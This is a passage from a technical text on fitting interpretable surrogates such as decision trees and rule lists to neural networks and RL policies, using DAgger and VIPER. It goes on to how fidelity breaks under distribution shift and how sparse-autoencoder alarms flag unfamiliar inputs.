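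Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game, with a human player in the role of the network and a linear model as the surrogate. More data from the human's laps did not reduce falls from the track, because the laps were nearly all alike and included few recoveries from mistakes. With DAgger, the model stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. In a *Super Mario* game, a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle took the network's role. A model fitted only to the program's runs often got stuck right against obstacles, a situation absent from its data. Models fitted with DAgger reached those situations in early rounds and learned to get out of them.

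DAgger guarantees that, after enough rounds, at least one surrogate has an error on the states it visits close to that of the best member of its family on all the states collected. If no small tree fits all those states well, the error stays high. The proof also requires a strongly convex loss, which decision trees don't have. The analyst also has to let bad early surrogates take control, which usually requires a simulator.

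A simpler way to collect examples of recovery is to disturb the network while it is in control. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (Al-Tamari and Kadour, 2026), a student project, added random noise to a network's actions as it balanced a pole, so the records included its responses to near-falls. A tree at most seven levels deep, fitted to these records, balanced the pole for all 1,000 steps in all 50 runs.

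Adding noise while training the original network can also help. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) found that in simulated walking tasks, a policy trained with extra motor noise can be better to imitate. This helps an engineer who can choose which network to train, but not an analyst who has to describe an existing one.

### VIPER: weighting states by the cost of a mistake

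DAgger counts every disagreement equally, although a wrong push matters little when the pole is nearly upright and a great deal when it is about to fall. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, add weights to DAgger in an algorithm called VIPER. The weight of a state $s$ is

$$w(s) = V^f(s) - \min_a Q^f(s, a)$$

where $V^f(s)$ is the total reward expected if the network acts from $s$ onwards, and $Q^f(s,a)$ is the total if the first action is $a$ and the network takes over afterwards. The weight is therefore the cost of the worst possible action. Before fitting each tree, VIPER resamples the data in proportion to these weights. If the worst push costs 150 points of reward in one state and 1 point in another, the first state appears 150 times as often in the new sample. For networks that output only action probabilities, VIPER uses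 their logarithms as $Q$.

The weights made the trees much smaller. On the Atari game Pong, with ball and paddle positions as inputs instead of pixels, VIPER's tree needed 769 nodes to match the network's perfect score of 21, while DAgger's needed 7,967. For a score of 20, the figures were 127 and 3,459. A tree with three nodes, which a person can read at a glance, earned a perfect reward for balancing a pole on a moving cart. Controlling a simulated running robot took 9,757 nodes, too many to read that way, and the tree earned 4,014 points compared with the network's 4,189.

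Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because software can prove properties of trees far more easily than of networks. For a simpler version of Pong, they extracted a 31-node tree that, like the network, played perfectly in 50 test games. A solver then checked every possible start and found one near the edge of the screen from which the tree's paddle swings back and forth and may miss the ball. The network did not fail from that start. They repaired the tree by adding a node and proved that the repaired tree never loses, but the proof covers only the tree. They note that they could not tell whether the network fails from other starts.

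### Landers, drones and power grids

In *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) compared rule lists fitted with and without DAgger as replacements for a network. The rules test whether features exceed thresholds, and he varied the thresholds to divide each feature into anywhere from 2 to 12 intervals. In a simulated moon landing, the network earned an average return of 221. Rule lists fitted only to the network's own runs crashed at every setting, with returns between −467 and −240, even though their agreement with the network on held-out states rose as the intervals became finer.

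With DAgger, the returns rose from −201 with 2 intervals to 155 with 12. At 12 intervals, the list had about 300 rules and still agreed with the network on only about 78% of its states. The remaining shortfall probably comes from the form of the surrogate, which more rounds of DAgger would not change.

Errors did less harm in other tasks. On Acrobot, where the goal is to swing up a two-part pendulum, lists fitted with and without DAgger did almost equally well, and the finest DAgger list scored −84.7 against the network's −84.3. Garrido-Merchán attributes this to small errors correcting themselves in this task. DAgger helped in pole balancing, where about 120 rules earned 98% of the network's return. Trees beat his rule lists by more than 75 points on average across the settings.

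Fitting on the network's own runs can also be enough when the disagreements occur in harmless states. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) replaced the networks controlling simulated drones with decision trees that agreed with them on 97.9% of held-out states. The drones move around a grid for up to 200 steps to capture three targets. Multiplying the 2.1% disagreement by 200 steps gives a worst-case increase of 4.2 in the probability of a collision, which is useless as a bound because no probability exceeds 1. The estimated collision probabilities were 0.3% for the trees and 0.2% for the networks. The gap was larger for the probability of capturing all three targets, which was 43.8% for the trees and 48.2% for the networks. Only 7% of the disagreements occurred when drones were close to colliding, while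 68% occurred in crowded areas, where coordination is hardest. Each tree had about 1,800 internal nodes, so these trees too are easier for software to check than for people to read.

Some recent work still reports how often the surrogate and the network agree on a set of test states. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) extracted a 100-leaf tree that matched the network's preferred action in 78.3% of the test states. To judge whether the other 21.7% matter, an operator would need to know what the different actions do to the grid. Like VIPER, *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (2025) takes the effects of different actions into account. It fits simple surrogates, such as linear policies, using estimates of how much better one action is than another.

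### High reward with low agreement

A surrogate can earn as much reward as the network while behaving differently. Al-Tamari and Kadour's tree kept the pole up in every run by rapidly switching the direction of its push, whereas the network pushed smoothly. On a real machine, the switching would cause more wear. Someone who used the tree to explain the network would also wrongly describe the network as jerky.

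Bastani and colleagues construct an extreme case. A player starts in the middle of a long corridor. A side door near the left end leads to a prize of $T$ points, and the right end has a prize that is smaller by less than one point. The network goes left and takes the door. A surrogate that always goes left disagrees with the network only at the door, but earns nothing. A surrogate that always goes right disagrees almost everywhere, but earns almost the full prize. The second surrogate is the better choice for earning points, although the first describes the network far better.

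Atari games show a milder version of the same effect. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) reports a logistic regression for *Ms. Pac-Man* that agreed with its network 82.9% of the time but played badly, and a tree for *Road Runner* that agreed only 54.7% of the time but played better than its network.

Optimising a surrogate for reward can therefore make it a worse description of the network. In one experiment, on a small grid with a key and a door, Garrido-Merchán stopped the networks' training early, extracted programs from them, and then edited the programs, keeping only edits that raised the return. The typical return rose from 0.60 to the best possible value, 0.81, but disagreement with the network also rose, from 29.2% to 31.5%. He calls the result a repaired program, not a faithful copy.

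The surrogate's purpose also determines which states matter. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) extracts a tree with DAgger, then has a language model use it to explain an agent's behaviour. The agent stays in control, so the explanation must be accurate for the states the agent visits. States that only the tree would reach matter much less, and in a small tree, fitting them uses leaves that could otherwise help fit the states the agent visits.

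### A new environment reopens the gap

DAgger and VIPER fit a surrogate to the states it reaches in one environment. In the pole example, DAgger might produce a tree that balances the pole through every gust of up to 1 degree. If gusts later reach 5 degrees, the tree's outermost leaf may again push too weakly, while the network still pushes by twice the lean.

Garrido-Merchán tested such a change with networks that learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on an 8×8 grid. He extracted surrogates on that grid and ran them on two other sizes without refitting. These are typical returns:

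| | 6×6 grid | 8×8 grid | 16×16 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Network** | 0.950 | 0.966 | 0.978 |
| **Tree using absolute coordinates** | 0 | 0.612 | 0 |
| **Tree using relative features** | 0.948 | 0.968 | 0.968 |
| **Rule list using relative features** | 0.947 | 0.950 | 0.988 |

The trees with absolute coordinates test, for example, whether the agent is in column 5 or beyond, which means something different on a grid of another size. A VIPER tree with the same coordinates also scored zero on both new grids, so VIPER's weights did not help. Features such as whether the agent is facing the door keep their meaning, and surrogates that used them worked on every grid.

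Agreement with the network on the original grid predicted these results poorly. The rule list agreed with the network on 90.7% of states and the tree with relative features on about 98.7%, but both transferred equally well. One of the rule list's conditions runs a built-in search for the shortest path, which helped it transfer. Its high return on the 16×16 grid shows that it solves the task, but not how often it picks the same action as the network.

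An analyst with a simulator of the new environment can run DAgger again in it. Without one, even a formal proof about the surrogate may not hold for the original network. Farooq and Iqbal's collision estimates assume that the drones start at random positions spread evenly over the grid. Their software can recalculate the trees' collision risk for drones that start in a cluster, without fitting new trees. But most disagreements between the trees and the networks occurred in crowded areas, so a clustered start would probably produce more disagreements, and the new estimate could be further from the networks' actual risk.

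## Recognising inputs on which the surrogate no longer represents the network

A surrogate keeps returning answers in a new environment whether or not they still match the network's. If the network can still be run, the simplest check is to give both models the new inputs and count how often they agree. This check doesn't need true labels, so the loan analyst can do it on the day the applications arrive, before anyone knows who will repay.

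### Comparing outputs on new inputs

Hoeffding's inequality gives the precision of this count. If the analyst draws $n$ independent inputs from $Q$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the measured share of agreements differs from $\mathrm{Fid}_Q(g)$ by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 1,000 inputs and 95% confidence, this margin is about 4.3 percentage points. If the models agree on 870 of the 1,000, fidelity on $Q$ is between 82.7% and 91.3%. Unlike the density-ratio bound, the margin does not grow with the distance between $P$ and $Q$. It is wider for small groups, reaching 19 points for self-employed applicants if there are only 50 of them. An analyst who repeats the check every month and wants 95% confidence in all twelve of a year's results together has to allow 5.6 points for each.

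The check requires a sample of the new inputs, which the analyst may not have yet. It also can't show that the surrogate's explanation is right. In the correlated-features example, the models still agree on half the applicants once the features become independent, but the surrogate's explanation is wrong for all of them because it relies on the wrong feature. The analyst could detect this error by changing one feature at a time and comparing how the two models' outputs change.

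### Rules for where two models differ

A fidelity of 87% doesn't say which applicants make up the other 13%. One way to find out is to mark each input "same" or "different" and fit a small tree to those marks. Haldar, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Differencing of Machine Learning Models*, propose a joint surrogate tree instead, which imitates both models at once:

1. Near the root, each split has to serve both models, so the algorithm picks the threshold that best separates the two sets of labels together.
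2. When one model's labels are all the same, or a single split would separate them perfectly, the tree branches into two subtrees, one for each model.
3. Wherever a leaf from one subtree overlaps a leaf from the other and their labels differ, the overlap becomes a rule.

A decision tree fitted jointly to two models can give rules for when the models differ. Under one such rule, from breast cancer data, a logistic regression and a random forest differ when one measurement is between 116.05 and 118.85 and another is below 0.1. Across 26 pairs of models, the joint trees produced an average of 21 rules, compared with 337 for two trees fitted separately, but they found fewer of the disagreements.

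The rules for flagging records on which two models disagree varied widely in how many disagreements they caught. On census data about income, a neural network and a set of boosted trees disagreed on 20% of test records. The rules caught 88% of these disagreements, and 96% of the records they flagged were real disagreements. On a dataset of waveforms, a neural network and a random forest disagreed on 11% of records. The rules caught 2% of these disagreements, and only 10% of the records they flagged were real disagreements, no better than picking at random. The rules generally did worse when disagreements were rare, so they may work poorly for a surrogate that starts with high fidelity. The test records came from the same data as the records used to fit the rules. After a shift, the analyst would need to fit new rules to new inputs.

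*Evaluation of Embedded AI Through Model Difference Analysis* (Deé-Lukács, Földvári and Pataricza, 2025) uses this method to compare a neural network that detects faults in a metro train's air supply with a decision tree weighted to catch almost every fault. The tree learned from recorded faults, not from the network's outputs, so it isn't a surrogate in the sense used here, but the comparison shows that two models can agree closely overall and still differ often on one kind of input. The two models agreed on 98.7% of about 303,000 readings, but on only 65% of the 11,060 readings that the tree classified as faults.

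They then fitted rules to the 137 readings on which the network was wrong and the tree was right. One rule covers oil temperatures from 66.6 to 70.2 when two pressures are also within certain ranges. Selecting these readings requires true labels, and the resulting rules help an engineer who wants to repair the network. Someone who wants to know where the tree misdescribes the network would need to fit rules to all 3,874 readings on which the two disagree.

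### Trees grown to explain a shift

The trees that Bewley and colleagues grow answer a related question, namely which groups account for a change in the network's average output. Their algorithm chooses splits that keep this sum small:

$$\sum_{\text{leaves } L} \big(P(L) + Q(L)\big)\,\big|\mathbb{E}_P[f \mid L] - \mathbb{E}_Q[f \mid L]\big|$$

Suppose a leaf holds 20% of the old applicants and 40% of the new ones, and the network's average score there has risen from 0.5 to 0.7. The leaf adds 0.12 to the sum. Suppose also that the network gives employees 0.4 and self-employed people 0.8, and that the self-employed share of the leaf has risen from a quarter to three quarters. Splitting the leaf on employment then reduces its contribution to zero. An ordinary surrogate tree might use that split elsewhere.

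Bewley and colleagues compared a diabetes network's predictions for patients with low and high family risk. An ordinary ten-leaf surrogate tree left 73% of the change in the average prediction unexplained, while a tree of the same size grown with the new criterion left 8.1%. Both trees had data from both groups, so the difference came from the choice of splits. The advantage was moderate on a home loan dataset. Across 250 shifts in census data, the unexplained share for neural networks averaged less than 6%.

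The analyst can look for leaves where the network's average output has moved, since the tree's description is out of date there. But a leaf whose average hasn't moved may still contain many inputs on which the tree and the network disagree.

### Warning signs in a replacement model

Researchers can compare a language model's next-token predictions with those of the replacement model on new text. They can also check a single layer using a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error. The autoencoder takes the network's own activation as input, so this error directly measures how much of that activation its features leave out. The number of active features is a less direct sign, because training pushes the autoencoder to describe familiar activations with few features, and unfamiliar ones often need more.

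Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, combine the two signs in an energy score:

$$F(x) = \frac{\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{s} + \sum_i z_i \log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

Here $x$ is the activation, $\hat{x}$ is its reconstruction, and $s$ is the median reconstruction error on the training data. The strength of feature $i$ is $z_i$, and $p_i$ is the share of training examples on which it is active. With natural logarithms, a feature active on 1% of training examples adds 4.6 to the score for each unit of strength, a feature active on half of them adds nothing, and a more common feature lowers the score.

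To test the score, they needed text that was certainly unfamiliar to a model. They trained a small GPT-2 with 25 million weights on simple stories that contain essentially no typos. The model read one character at a time, so a typo could not change how the text was divided into tokens. They then put one typo, such as two swapped neighbouring letters, into a varying share of the words. The number of active features rose almost linearly with the share of misspelt words. When every word had a typo, the sixth layer had nearly 30% more active features than on clean text.

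The average energy score rose from 527.9 on clean stories to 568.7 when half the words had typos, and it was 600.4 on Shakespeare. As the formula is written, an input with the median reconstruction error gets only 1 from the first term. Unless the researchers scaled the errors differently, nearly all of these totals must come from the features, and a large reconstruction error could go unnoticed in the sum. Reporting the two terms separately would be safer.

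With typos in 80% of words, the score separated the two kinds of text very well:

| Alarm threshold, in standard deviations above the clean average | Clean samples flagged | Typo samples missed |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 14.8% | 0% |
| **2** | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| **3** | 0.2% | 11.4% |

Even the middle threshold produces mostly false alarms if unusual text is rare. If 100 of 10,000 samples have typos, it flags nearly all of those 100 but also about 228 clean ones. Milder changes are harder to detect. With typos in 20% of words, a sample with typos scored higher than a clean one in about 82% of pairs.

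### What the extra features mean

Suresh and colleagues conclude that the language model itself uses more concepts, many of them spurious, when its input is unfamiliar. But their autoencoder also learned only from clean stories, so it may describe the network's response to typos poorly. Suppose the autoencoder has two features at right angles, and the network marks a typo by adding a single vector that points halfway between them. The autoencoder can reconstruct that vector with zero error by activating both features, so one change in the network appears as two extra features, whose labels may have nothing to do with typos.

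In the same study, typos in only 5% of the words of exam questions lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 66.7% to 51.0%. This shows that typos affect the model, but not that the extra features correctly describe the effect. Autoencoders with different random starting weights gave nearly identical results, but they all learned from the same clean text, so their agreement doesn't show that the description is correct either.

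A better test would be to fit a second autoencoder, with the same size and sparsity penalty, to the network's activations on a mix of clean and misspelt text. If the number of active features on new misspelt text fell to the clean level, the first autoencoder's limited training would explain most of the increase. If it stayed high, the network would probably be doing something more complicated. Researchers could also replace the activations with their reconstructions and run the rest of the network. If this changed the predictions much more on misspelt text than on clean text, the autoencoder would be missing something that affects predictions on misspelt text.

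An earlier study by the same group comes close to the first test. In *From Noise to Narrative*, Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025) fitted autoencoders to an image network's activations on 1.3 million pictures of pure noise. Many of the features responded to coherent groups of real photographs. Adding some of them to the network's activations changed its label on all 32 neutral pictures in a test batch. Because the autoencoders had learned only from noise, unfamiliar inputs can't explain these features. The result therefore favours the view that the network itself imposes structure on meaningless input, but it doesn't show that these features affected the network's output on the noise.

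Removing features tests their effect more directly. In the 2025 study, a language model summarised articles, and the researchers scored each summary from 0 to 1 for content the article didn't support. Setting ten features to zero lowered the average score of the worst quarter of summaries from 0.91 to 0.72. Some of that drop could have other causes, because the procedure also replaced the activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, and almost any disturbance will improve the average of a group chosen for its bad scores. Removing ten random features from the same reconstruction would show how much of the drop to attribute to the ten chosen features.

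### False alarms and misses

All these alarms respond to unusual inputs, but an unusual input need not cause disagreement. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) points out that a model may handle unfamiliar inputs correctly and get familiar-looking ones wrong. The same is true of disagreement between a surrogate and its network. When a network returns the lower of two ratings, an additive surrogate with straight ends matches it exactly at $(5, 5)$, far outside the surrogate's data. A small tree may disagree with the network about many ordinary applicants because it has too few leaves.

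An alarm based on the network's activations can also miss inputs on which the surrogate fails. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) points out that such detectors test whether an input produces unusual internal features, not whether it comes from another distribution. In the example of the correlated features, strange values of $x_1$ would change the surrogate's answers but not the network's activations, so the alarm would not go off.

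Reconstruction error can also be low far from the data. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, prove this for linear autoencoders and give examples with ReLUs. If all the training points lie on the line $x_1 = x_2$, an autoencoder can learn to reproduce that line and will then also reproduce $(100, 100)$ perfectly. A surrogate tree's predictions would have stopped changing long before that point. In another example, an autoencoder trained on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s reconstructed a shape resembling none of them with an error of 0.014, while its lowest error on any training digit was 8.47. Whether such failures occurred depended on the random seed and even changed from one round of training to the next, so a successful test of one autoencoder is little evidence that another is reliable. These were ordinary autoencoders applied to the data themselves.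 Sparse autoencoders applied to a network's activations may fail less often or in other ways.

Even when the number of active features is fixed, which ones are active can be informative. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) compare an image's active features at several layers with the average for the class the network predicts. Of the eight methods they tested on a vision transformer, theirs had the best average score at recognising images of unfamiliar kinds. With a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary images, it missed only 3.5% of handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs the network was trained on, but 83.8% of images in the hardest set.

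None of these studies measured how well an alarm predicts disagreement between a surrogate and its network. An analyst can measure this on a sample where she runs both models. Suppose an alarm flags 200 of 1,000 applicants, and the models disagree on 60 of those and on 40 of the other 800. The alarm then has 140 false positives and misses 40 disagreements. If she limits queries by running the network only on flagged applicants, she will find the false positives but none of the missed disagreements, so she should use some of her queries on a random sample of unflagged applicants.
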